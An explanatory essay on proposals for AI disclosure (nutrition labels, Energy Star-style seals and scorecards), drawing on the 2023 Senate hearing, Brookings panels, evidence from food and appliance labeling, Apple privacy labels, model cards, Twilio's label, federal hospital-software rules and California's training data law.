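# Nutrition labels, Energy Star and testing scorecards as models for AI disclosure

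## What did Senator Blumenthal and Brookings propose?

An AI nutrition label is a short, standard statement about an AI system, modeled on the panel on packaged food. It might list the system's training data, its test scores and where it tends to fail. Since about 2020, American politicians, policy researchers and companies have proposed such labels, and several similar kinds of disclosure, to help people judge systems they cannot inspect themselves.

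The proposals conflate three forms of disclosure. A *content label* is a standard panel of facts about a product, usually supplied by its maker. A *seal*, such as the Energy Star mark on efficient appliances, shows that a product has met a set threshold, but not by how much. A *scorecard* is a published comparison of products on the same test or checklist, compiled by someone other than the maker.

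Nutrition labels, Energy Star and testing scorecards all came up in one question at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for his criticism of current AI. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that scorecards and nutrition labels could "encourage competition based on safety and trustworthiness", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

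When the questions began, Blumenthal cited face recognition testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST tests programs from many vendors and publishes the results, which Blumenthal called a scorecard. He said the scorecard does not settle every issue with face recognition but is useful for showing what the systems can do and where they go wrong. He then asked Altman whether independent testing labs should provide scorecards and nutrition labels for AI, packaging that would tell people whether they could trust the content, what the ingredients were and what "garbage" might have gone in. A list of ingredients is a content label, a verdict on trust is closer to a seal, and NIST's published comparison is a scorecard.

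Altman called it "a great idea". He wanted companies to publish their own test results before release, with the strengths and weaknesses of each model, and he also wanted independent audits. He thought users already had a fair sense of where the models make mistakes, but worried they would check less as the models got better.

Blumenthal had moved on to jobs by the time he called on the other two witnesses, and Montgomery answered only on jobs. Her opening statement had proposed a narrower kind of disclosure, which would not let buyers compare products. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Companies would tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and let them reach a human being. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the system's impact, including how it performs on tests for bias, and attest that they had done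 so.

Marcus was "absolutely" for the labels, but he raised a difficulty that neither Blumenthal nor Altman had mentioned. A language model may answer a test question correctly because it worked out the answer or because the question was in its training data, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. The more of the test the training data contain, the less reliably the score predicts how the model will handle something new. So scientists need to know what went into a model before they can say how accurate it is. If Marcus is right, a scorecard for AI can't replace a content label but depends on one, and that label would have to be fuller than most companies would volunteer.

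### The Brookings rating

The idea came up earlier at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Nicol Turner Lee, a sociologist who directs its Center for Technology Innovation, had been arguing for an "Energy Star rating" for algorithms since before the pandemic. She explained where the idea came from at an October 2020 panel, transcribed in Brookings's *Could Rating Systems Encourage Responsible AI?* (2020). Her dishwasher broke while she was writing a paper on algorithmic bias, and the first thing that drew her attention in the shop was the big yellow Federal Trade Commission (FTC) label on each machine's efficiency.

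That yellow label is the EnergyGuide, not Energy Star. The FTC requires the EnergyGuide, which shows an appliance's estimated energy use beside the range for similar models. Energy Star is a voluntary seal run by the Environmental Protection Agency. The mix-up matters because the proposal is also unclear about whether it calls for a scale or a seal. A buyer can use a scale to choose the less bad of two bad products, but can't do that with a seal, because it doesn't show how far products without it fell short.

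Turner Lee's panelists supported the goal but doubted most of the proposed ways to reach it. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University cited earlier labels for technology. P3P, a scheme from around 2000 for matching websites to their users' privacy preferences, failed, as did Do Not Track, a proposed standard for opting out of online tracking. He blamed both failures on a lack of industry buy-in. The V-chip, which lets parents block television programs by their ratings for violence, sex and language, did go into use. The government required manufacturers to install the chip and broadcasters to transmit the codes, though broadcasters chose the ratings themselves. MacCarthy concluded that an AI rating would have to be mandatory. He was not sure that information would be enough, however, since for some algorithms the issue is whether anyone should use them for a given purpose at all. For high-risk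 uses he preferred something like drug approval, in which the company does the analysis and a regulator reviews it before the product goes on sale.

John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow who also works at UCLA, objected that an algorithm has far more dimensions than a dishwasher, for which a shopper needs to know only how much power and water it uses and perhaps how loud it is. Even "biased" has several mathematical definitions, and reasonable people disagree about which to use. (The transcript prints the point about bias under MacCarthy's name, but it appears to be Villasenor's.) He also worried that any label based on the maker's documents could be out of date. For example, one person might draw a flowchart in 2017, another might write the code in 2019 and leave, and a third might update it in 2020, by which time the flowchart would no longer match the product.

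Elham Tabassi, then chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that certification needs a written requirement, a way to find out whether the product meets it, and an independent body to attest that it does. A maker can attest to its own product, but that doesn't count as certification. She said the field had no standard tests in 2020 for bias, security weaknesses or explainability, and that a label issued without them could create "a false sense of confidence". She added that the same technology carries different risks in different uses, such as when face recognition is used to unlock a phone or in police work.

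Frida Polli, who ran a company that sells hiring algorithms, argued that a nutrition label helps only because readers can compare it with a recommended daily allowance, and that AI had no such figure. She wanted auditors to examine outcomes more than process, and to use human recruiters as the baseline, much as a drug trial includes patients who get no drug. Her company had already let a third party audit its system without publishing its source code, which partly addresses the usual objection that audits would expose trade secrets.

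Polli also objected to Turner Lee's most distinctive proposal, that ordinary users contribute to the rating by reporting how an algorithm had treated them. Turner Lee wanted these reports because a system that works in the laboratory may work worse for women or for people with dark skin. Polli replied that anyone can tell when a dishwasher breaks, but people are poor judges of whether an algorithm treated them fairly, so a discriminatory product with a pleasant interface might get excellent reviews. Polli seems right about a single rejected loan application, because the applicant never sees what happened to anyone else. The objection is weaker when users can see the failure, as when a face recognition system does not recognize them.

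Turner Lee set out the scheme in a chapter for an Oxford University Press handbook in 2022. It would rate algorithms used in areas where mistakes are hard to undo, such as lending, hiring, education and health care. At a webinar on the chapter, the Brookings Institution's *How Incentive-Based Rating Systems Can Mitigate Online Biases* (2022), she said that industry, government agencies and consumer groups would agree on the standards, and she described the framework as self-regulatory. The chapter also offers developers, and companies that license their products, a checklist of questions on matters such as the diversity of the team and the quality of the data. In TechTarget's *AI systems need Energy Star-like rating, says policy expert*, a report on a conference talk, Turner Lee says that testing and auditing tools are the responsibility of the scientist or the company and "not the responsibility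 of government".

She presented the idea to the Senate in November 2023, in a written statement published by the Brookings Institution. The rating described in the statement would show a model's accuracy and efficiency "as well as the flaws and other shortcomings". The rating is not one of the statement's three formal recommendations, which are consumer disclosure standards for high-risk systems, a national commission, and a right for people harmed by AI to sue.

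Neither the webinar nor the statement specifies a test, a passing score or a body to award and revoke the mark. Turner Lee also does not explain how user complaints would become a rating. At different times she describes a seal that promises an algorithm will not discriminate, a rating that exposes flaws, and a channel for user reviews, and these would need different institutions.

John Breyault of the National Consumers League made what is probably the most damaging criticism at the 2022 webinar. Energy Star works when shoppers can choose between products, but a defendant whose judge uses a sentencing algorithm cannot choose a different one, and many people do not know that AI is being used to judge them. For high-risk uses, Breyault preferred the UL mark, the safety certification on the back of most electrical appliances. The UL mark is also a seal, but building codes and insurers often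 require it, so it works as a condition of entry to the market and hardly depends on buyers noticing it. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought either model was a good idea but doubted that government could run one, because it lacked the trained people to certify anything at scale.

### From buyers to government

The federal government took up the label in March 2024, after the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability the previous spring and received more than 1,400. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, which Goodman (2024) wrote with NTIA's staff, advised federal agencies to work with companies and others on standard disclosures about training data, performance, limitations, appropriate use and testing. These could reach the public through "nutrition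 labels" or through documents that developers already issue: model cards on a model's uses, test results and limits, system cards on whole products, and datasheets on training data. Goodman thought legislation could speed this up, but that agencies did not need to wait for it.

She argued for labels much as Blumenthal did, saying that openness lets companies compete on safety and trustworthiness. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the report's chapter on the subject, NTIA was more specific about the format. It said a label should give the most important information about a model in a brief, standard and comparable form, with more detailed layers beneath it for experts. NTIA cited a label by the software company Twilio as an example of how one might look. It also complained that existing model cards differed so much in content that readers could not compare models or tell whether a developer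 had left something out on purpose.

NTIA, however, classed labels as guidance. As a regulatory measure, NTIA (2024) recommended in its fact sheet that agencies require independent audits of high-risk systems, in some cases before release.

Blumenthal went further in September 2025, when he and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican at the 2023 hearing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to take part before deploying them or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would test for dangers such as loss of control over a system or its use as a weapon, and the findings would help Congress design permanent oversight. The bill would not give buyers a label or a published ranking.

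In 2023 Blumenthal wanted test results to help people choose between products, but in 2025 he wanted them to help officials decide what to do about the most dangerous ones. Altman had suggested something similar at the hearing, when he told the senators that they might consider licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold. The change makes sense for the risks in the bill. Customers can use test results to choose a chatbot that makes fewer errors, but they have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

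### Who measures, and how disclosure could work

The forms differ mainly in who does the work.

| Form | Who measures | Who checks | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content label | Usually the maker | Possibly no one, unless a regulator or auditor steps in | A list of facts to interpret |
| Seal | The maker or a laboratory, against a fixed threshold | The body that awards the seal, or an independent certifier | A yes, or no mark at all |
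| Scorecard | An outside body, with the same test or checklist for every product | The compiler, whose methods others can examine if it publishes them | Results to compare across products |

Content labels, seals and scorecards can each be mandatory or voluntary. A law may require a content label, which is mandated disclosure, while a purchaser or an insurer may insist on a seal that no law requires. A content label depends on the maker's honesty and care, which was the problem with Villasenor's outdated flowchart. A seal's value depends on its threshold, which Turner Lee never set. A scorecard needs a test that measures what readers care about, and Marcus doubted that anyone could interpret such a test properly without the training data.

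A label or score could help in two ways. Buyers may read it and choose differently, creating the competition that Blumenthal and NTIA had in mind. Or makers may change the product because they know others will see the label or score, even if few buyers read it. Turner Lee also counted on this second effect. She thought a rating would push developers to test more thoroughly, and that companies would do a lot to avoid bad press.

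MacCarthy's 2020 account of a hospital algorithm is some reason to take the second route seriously. The software helped decide which patients got extra care. Black patients made up 17 percent of those it recommended, but would have made up 45 percent if it had been unbiased. The developer had never run that analysis, but after outside researchers did, it worked with them and greatly improved the product. Patients had not chosen the software and could not switch to another. Hospitals bought it, just as employers buy hiring algorithms and banks buy lending algorithms, so a label that relies on choice would have to make an institution care about errors that affect someone else.

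## Have food labels, Energy Star and later product labels worked?

The Nutrition Facts panel and Energy Star, two of the models for AI labels, have been around long enough to judge. Both have probably changed what companies make, though not quite in the way that people who copy them assume. Apple's privacy labels and the US Cyber Trust Mark applied the idea to software and connected devices, with worse results.

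### Nutrition Facts

The Nutrition Facts panel is a content label. Congress required it on most packaged food through the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The panel lists serving size, number of servings, calories, and the amounts of nutrients such as fat, sodium, fiber and vitamins. It compares many of these amounts with a recommended daily value, the kind of reference figure that Frida Polli said AI lacks. A separate list names the ingredients in order of weight.

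Manufacturers supply the numbers on nutrition labels, and the FDA does not approve them before sale. The rules allow some error, according to a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A food may contain up to 20 percent more calories, fat or sugar than stated. A naturally occurring vitamin must reach at least 80 percent of the stated amount, and an added vitamin must reach all of it.

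*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Introducing labels cut people's intake of calories by 6.6 percent and total fat by 10.6 percent, and raised their vegetable consumption by 13.5 percent. It had no significant effect on their intake of saturated fat, fruit or whole grains, according to *Front and center* (2018), a summary from Tufts University, which led the research.

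Labeling had its biggest effect on recipes, reducing the artificial trans fat in products by 64.3 percent and sodium by 8.9 percent. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that both are additives, which companies may find easier to change than the fat or calories already in the ingredients. The researchers found no significant change in the sugar, saturated fat or fiber content of products, but few studies had measured these.

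The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37.5 to 91.1 percent. Many of the 60 studies did not assign labels at random, and those in restaurants often followed people for a single meal. The pooled results also cover menus, shelf placards and marks on the front of the package, so they don't isolate the effect of the FDA's panel. In the United States, the panel gained a line for trans fat in 2006, when bad publicity, lawsuits and local bans were also pushing companies to cut it. The FDA evidently didn't think the label was enough, because in 2015 it withdrew its general approval for the oils that were the main source of artificial trans fat.

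It is unclear how much the format matters. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, and concluded that having the information may matter more than how it looks. Song and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, included more recent studies and found large differences. Nutrient warnings multiplied the odds that people would choose a healthier product by 3.61, while traffic-light labels, which color nutrients red, amber or green, multiplied them by 1.5. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, 78 percent would do so with a warning and 60 percent with a traffic light. Nobody knows how long such effects last. A 2025 modeling study for England, *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, assumed that they persist because evidence was lacking.

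All of this assumes the numbers are right, and regulators have done little to check them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, cite food labels as a warning to people who want similar disclosures about AI training data. They write that in 1994, 48 percent of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

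GAO's fuller figures are more favorable. The FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and again in 1996, and found that 87 percent of nutrient values were within the allowed range the first time and 91 percent the second. Vitamins A and C were the worst in 1994, each with 48 percent of samples out of range. By 1996 vitamin C had fallen to 12 percent, but vitamin A, at 47 percent, and iron, at 31 percent, had barely changed. Besides the two injunctions, the FDA had seized goods 21 times, and it turned away about 2,500 imported product lines a year over labeling.

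Shen and colleagues are right, however, that public checking nearly stopped. As of 2008, the FDA had not tested random samples since the 1990s and had no plans to do so. It did test 1,651 products between 2000 and 2006 and found violations in 24 percent. But investigators often picked products because they had spotted an obvious error, such as a candy bar whose panel listed no fat or sugar. The FDA's nutrition office had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff for food labeling. When GAO asked for the 2007 test results, the agency could not provide them because the person who analyzed the data had retired.

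Consumers cannot make up for weak enforcement by suing under federal law, but competitors can sue over deceptive claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola pomegranate drink. Competitors can also gather their own evidence, since anyone can buy a can of soup and pay a laboratory to measure the salt. That may help explain why most of the numbers on labels were about right despite the weak enforcement.

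### Energy Star

Energy Star began in 1992 as a voluntary seal for computers and monitors, and now covers more than 60 kinds of product. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a separate threshold for each. EPA's *How a Product Earns the ENERGY STAR Label* requires that the category offer significant energy savings nationwide, and that buyers recover any extra cost through lower bills within a reasonable time. More than one manufacturer must be able to reach the threshold without proprietary technology, and testing must be able to verify that a product meets it.

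The EPA also raises the threshold over time, and considers doing so once certified products make up half of a market. For long-lived products such as home appliances, it may consider an increase every three years or at a share of about 35 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. Otherwise nearly every product would eventually carry the seal, and buyers couldn't use it to choose between them.

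For most of Energy Star's history, manufacturers vouched for their own products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake companies and applied for the seal for 20 products that did not exist. The program approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner that its maker's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. EPA officials said that the clock's energy figures were plausible, so probably no one had read the description.

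Only four of the 20 products needed an independent check. The program rejected only two products, a fan and a light bulb, both from this group, because the manufacturer could not show the required outside verification. The form for the third, an air cleaner, lacked the required safety file number from an outside laboratory, but officials accepted an emailed assurance and approved it. The fourth, a string of decorative lights, got no answer. So the checks worked when officials carried them out. GAO did not test products already on sale, so the exercise shows how easily a dishonest company could get the seal, but not how many real products fell short.

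The EPA had already planned to tighten the rules, and in 2011 it began to require third-party certification, according to the Department of Energy (DOE, 2013). A recognized laboratory must now test a product, and a certification body must review the results, before the product can carry the label. Certifiers also test products on sale. In 2023 they tested 1,218 models, and the EPA disqualified 74 (EPA, 2024). The agency calls this a 94 percent compliance rate, but the figure is approximate because some of the 74 may have failed tests in an earlier year. Certifiers tested nearly three-quarters as many models in that one year as the FDA tested foods in seven years.

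Manufacturers can cheat on energy tests even when the laboratory is honest. According to GAO, Consumer Reports and the Energy Department's inspector general had found that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate test results. An appliance could then score well in the laboratory but use more power at home.

Even without cheating, manufacturers design to the threshold. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde 2022) examined the full-size refrigerators on sale in the United States from 2003. To earn the Energy Star label, a refrigerator had to use at least 10 percent less electricity than the federal limit until 2004, then 15 percent less, and 20 percent less from 2008. At each stage, most models just met either the federal limit or the Energy Star requirement. Manufacturers brought out new models in the year the EPA announced a tougher threshold, which suggests they could have made them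 earlier. Few went beyond the threshold unless another increase was coming.

Houde also found that certified refrigerators cost 1 to 6 percent more because of the seal, so companies captured part of what buyers were willing to pay for it. Some buyers were willing to pay much more for the seal than they could expect to save on electricity. Others ignored it and relied on the cost estimates on the EnergyGuide label, and a large share did not consider energy use at all. Houde (2018) concluded in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* that the simple seal may get some people to think about energy but may discourage others from working through the more accurate figures. The seal could therefore raise or lower energy use overall.

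EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), which took effect on March 3, made the Energy Department the program's lead agency. EPA head Lee Zeldin had talked of either moving the program there or privatizing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026). The two agencies released a transition plan in August and expect to finish the move by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). They didn't need a vote in Congress because the 2005 law that establishes the program leaves them to divide the work. It is too early to know whether testing will suffer. A license fee could fund the program without federal money. Houde estimated that a fee could cover the running costs with little harm to the environment, but that consumers would pay nearly all of it.

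### Apple's privacy labels

Apple has required developers to publish privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020. Each label sorts the kinds of data an app collects into three categories: data used to track the user, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. Developers supply this information themselves, and Apple told users, on a page reached through the label, that it had not verified it.

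Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, compared Apple's privacy labels with the behavior of 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22 percent of the apps were labeled as collecting no data. Of these, 80 percent contained at least one software library used for tracking, and 69 percent contacted a known tracking company's servers when first opened. The second figure is stronger evidence, since an app can contain a library without using it. Neither figure proves that a label broke Apple's rules, because Apple does not count data as collected if the recipient keeps it only long enough to answer a request. But it is hard to believe that so many trackers discarded the data that quickly.

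Some of the errors were unintentional. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in the label for an app they had built, and saw them make mistakes and misunderstand the questions. A developer who adds another company's code may not know all the data it sends. Food makers have an easier job because they can have a laboratory test the finished product without knowing how a supplier made each ingredient.

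### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to avoid this problem when it created the US Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024. The mark is a voluntary seal for connected devices such as baby monitors, security cameras and fitness trackers. Accredited laboratories test a device against security criteria from NIST, and an approved administrator decides whether it may carry the mark. A code beside the mark links to details such as how long the maker will supply security updates. The mark combines a seal with a content label and requires an outside check from the start, which Energy Star did not do for nearly two decades.

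The White House announced the mark's launch in January 2025, with the safety-testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator. That June, the FCC's new leadership was investigating the company's ties to China, and in December UL Solutions withdrew. The program began 2026 with no lead administrator and no certified products, so it offers no evidence yet on whether buyers would use the mark or manufacturers would improve their devices to earn it. Federal purchasing is one likely source of demand, since executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump direct the government to require the mark on the consumer devices it buys from January 2027. Energy Star has long had similar help, because federal agencies must generally buy efficient products and many rebates depend on the seal.

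### Does anyone have to read the label?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, made the best-known case against mandated disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must pick the right facts, and companies must state them clearly. People must then read the facts, understand them and use them to make a better choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. People encounter far more disclosures than they could read, and many would rather not study a complicated decision. Simpler forms don't help much, because the decision stays complicated. A former FDA commissioner, quoted by Shen and colleagues, similarly complained that only someone with the "hermeneutic abilities of a Talmudic scholar" could decipher food labels.

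The best answer came seven years earlier, in *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They studied 18 disclosure policies and agreed that many were ineffective or even counterproductive. The successful ones gave people information they could use just as they were making a decision they already faced, and companies noticed the change in demand and responded. Los Angeles restaurants, for instance, post a hygiene grade in the window, where people see it as they decide whether to go in. So the dispute is mainly about whether good design can make disclosure work often enough to justify it.

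Nutrition Facts is the only one of the four labels required by law, so it is the only direct test of mandated disclosure. Energy Star and the Cyber Trust Mark are voluntary, and Apple's label is a condition of selling in its store. Ben-Shahar and Schneider look too pessimistic about food labels, since people cut their calories by 6.6 percent, which they would not have done if no one used the labels. But the studies behind that figure include menus and shelf placards, which fit Fung, Graham and Weil's advice better than a panel on the back of a package.

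Energy Star also fits Fung, Graham and Weil's advice, because a shopper can read the seal at a glance while comparing refrigerators. Some buyers in Houde's study relied on it, though they valued it at far more than the electricity they could expect to save. Apple's labels are harder for Fung, Graham and Weil to explain. They appear on the page where people decide whether to download an app, but this placement makes an inaccurate label more harmful, because a privacy-conscious user who relies on it may choose an app that tracks them.

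Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case is weakest where a label leads companies to change the product, whether or not customers read it. A food company may not want to print a high trans fat figure that journalists, rivals and lawyers can see. Refrigerator makers redesigned their products to qualify for Energy Star, so even the large share of buyers who ignored energy use got more efficient refrigerators.

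Makers respond to labels in whatever way costs them least. Food companies removed an additive, and refrigerator makers improved their models enough to meet the threshold but mostly went no further. If no one checks an app's label, leaving data off it costs the developer less than reducing what the app collects.

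## What do model cards and AI nutrition labels tell their readers?

AI developers, like app developers, write their own labels, and usually no one checks them. These labels range from one page to more than a hundred.

### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card has nine sections: basic details, intended uses, factors that may affect performance, measures of performance, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group.

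"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists recommended uses, such as finding smiling photos or describing pictures to blind people. It lists judging emotions as a use to avoid, because the people who labeled the photos recorded only how a face looked. The test results show that the program's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and that it missed more real smiles among men than among women. The card's caveats include the photo collection's lack of labels for race or skin type, which meant the card could not show whether the program did worse on darker skin.

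Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a companion document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet on their characteristics and recommended use. The people who compile a dataset answer dozens of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. If the data describe people, the compilers also state whether those people knew about the collection and consented.

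Few buyers will read all that. The Data Nutrition Project, a research group that began at Harvard and MIT, condenses much of the same information into a Dataset Nutrition Label. The 2018 prototype had panels for a dataset's origin, variables and basic statistics, and could compare the data with outside sources such as the census. A later version added warnings about particular uses. The label for a collection of skin photographs, for instance, might warn that few of them show dark skin, so a cancer detector trained on them may miss tumors in some patients. Such a warning is more useful to a nonspecialist than a table of statistics, but someone has to foresee the use and write the warning.

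Model cards often leave out the information that buyers most need. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads rose moderately afterward. This suggests that developers may benefit from a good card, though a download doesn't show that anyone read it.

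The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Among the leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their main models, and Google publishes model cards. These report many evaluations, many of them on safety, including whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, how often it complies with harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users or overseers. The gap is instead that the results are hard to compare, because the companies choose most of the tests themselves.

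They disclose far less about training data, often just a paragraph on broad sources such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic (model-generated) data. They also generally omit the model's size. Outsiders have asked for much more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' openness, has ten items on data alone. Without such facts, readers cannot rule out benchmark contamination, the problem Gary Marcus raised at the 2023 Senate hearing.

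### Twilio's label

Twilio, which sells software that companies use to call and text their customers, introduced its AI Nutrition Facts in 2023. The label looks like a food panel and fits on a page. NTIA cited this label as its example, but a buyer can check only some of the lines.

| Lines on the label | What they cover | Can a buyer check? |
|---|---|---|
| Optional feature | Whether the customer can turn the AI off | Yes, by trying it |
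| Model type and base model | Whether the AI predicts or generates, and which model it runs on | Partly, if the model's supplier confirms it |
| Use of customer data | Whether the data train the base model or go to its vendor, and whether training data are anonymous | No, without an audit |
| Deletion and retention | Whether customers can delete data, and how long Twilio keeps them | Partly, since copies may remain out of sight |
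| Human in the loop, logging and auditing | Whether people can review the AI's work and trace what it did | Mostly, by using the product |
| Guardrails and consistency | Whether the product has limits on its behavior and gives consistent results | Only by running tests |

Most answers on the label are "yes", "no" or a short description. The label has no line for an error rate, so a buyer could compare two products' privacy terms but not how accurately they transcribe calls. The lines on customer data are still useful, even though a buyer can't check them, because a company that has published a plain "no" will find it harder to defend doing the opposite.

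### The federal label for hospital software

One federal rule made an AI label compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, sets the requirements for certified health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In 2021, 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians had certified software, according to ONC (2025).

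From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified health software to give users 31 facts about the predictive tools its developer supplied, such as a sepsis alert. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2023), a summary by a health technology association, lists most of them. Users could look up who developed and paid for a tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, what data it learned from, whether it used details such as a patient's race or language, and how valid and fair its predictions were in testing. The rule covered everything from simple risk calculators to large language models.

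The rule had two large exceptions. Developers had to report performance on outside data, or on the hospital's own patients, only if such results were available. If a tool came from another company, the software could mark a fact as missing.

Even a complete label might not have exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm that Mark MacCarthy described at Brookings. The software predicted the cost of care about equally well for Black and white patients, so a fairness score for those predictions could have looked fine. The bias arose because the software used cost as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A careful reader might have caught the problem elsewhere on the label by noticing that a tool meant to find the sickest patients predicted costs instead.

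In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" these requirements, which it called AI model cards. ONC's overview of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, also calls for removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, cut only 14, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It did drop the model cards and the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on December 28, so the label will have lasted just under two years.

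According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The health department expects to save $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole package.

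Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety, and they seem to be right. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study training data and usually can't switch to another sepsis alert. The hospital can study the data and choose a different product before it signs a contract. Without the label, it can still demand the same facts as a condition of purchase, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a small clinic will have less bargaining power than a large hospital chain.

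Hospitals also need records of how a tool performs in use, because a label written beforehand can't include those results. Medicare is testing AI in six states to review treatment requests, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the trial through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and human reviewers raised the approval rate to 84 percent.

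### California's training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, and how the developer processed them. It must also disclose whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. Shen and colleagues use the law to illustrate three weaknesses in such rules, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps.

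The specification gap is the difference between what lawmakers want a disclosure to achieve and what they require companies to disclose. A California Assembly committee argued that people could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product, and other supporters of the disclosure law hoped it would ease copyright and privacy disputes. But a novelist who learns that a company trained on copyrighted books still doesn't know whether it used hers. She would need a way to check whether the data include a given text, and no current law provides one. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent the public would need a large random sample or the entire dataset. Even then, the auditor would not know whether the model is fair, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training.

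Lobbying widened the gap. Industry groups objected that the bill would expose trade secrets, and legislators reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and accepted ranges instead of exact counts. They also limited the bill to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill out of concern about AI that evaluates workers and job applicants, but the law does not cover the many such tools that are not generative.

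California's AB 2013 does not assign an agency to check companies' training data summaries or set a standard format for them. The attorney general could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The European Union's AI Act also requires a training data summary, but allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Private plaintiffs in California would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and even then could not collect penalties. A company that admits to using copyrighted books also gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so disclosing too little may cost it less than disclosing fully.

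The companies' first summaries were mostly vague. OpenAI posted a short statement that it uses public data, partner data, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google covered all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief statement, but admitted that some of its data may be copyrighted and some include personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright.

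Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. The complaint calls the disclosures "a roadmap" for competitors. This description is hard to reconcile with what xAI's competitors posted. If OpenAI's statement is enough to comply, companies can follow the law while revealing almost nothing.

Better enforcement would not close the impact gap, because accurate disclosures may not change what companies do. Ordinary readers would struggle with a full account of the training data. They may also have no better product to choose, since most large models are trained on as much of the internet as their developers can collect. Companies can also comply unhelpfully, for example by listing thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter. Similarly, after US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen,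 more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little.

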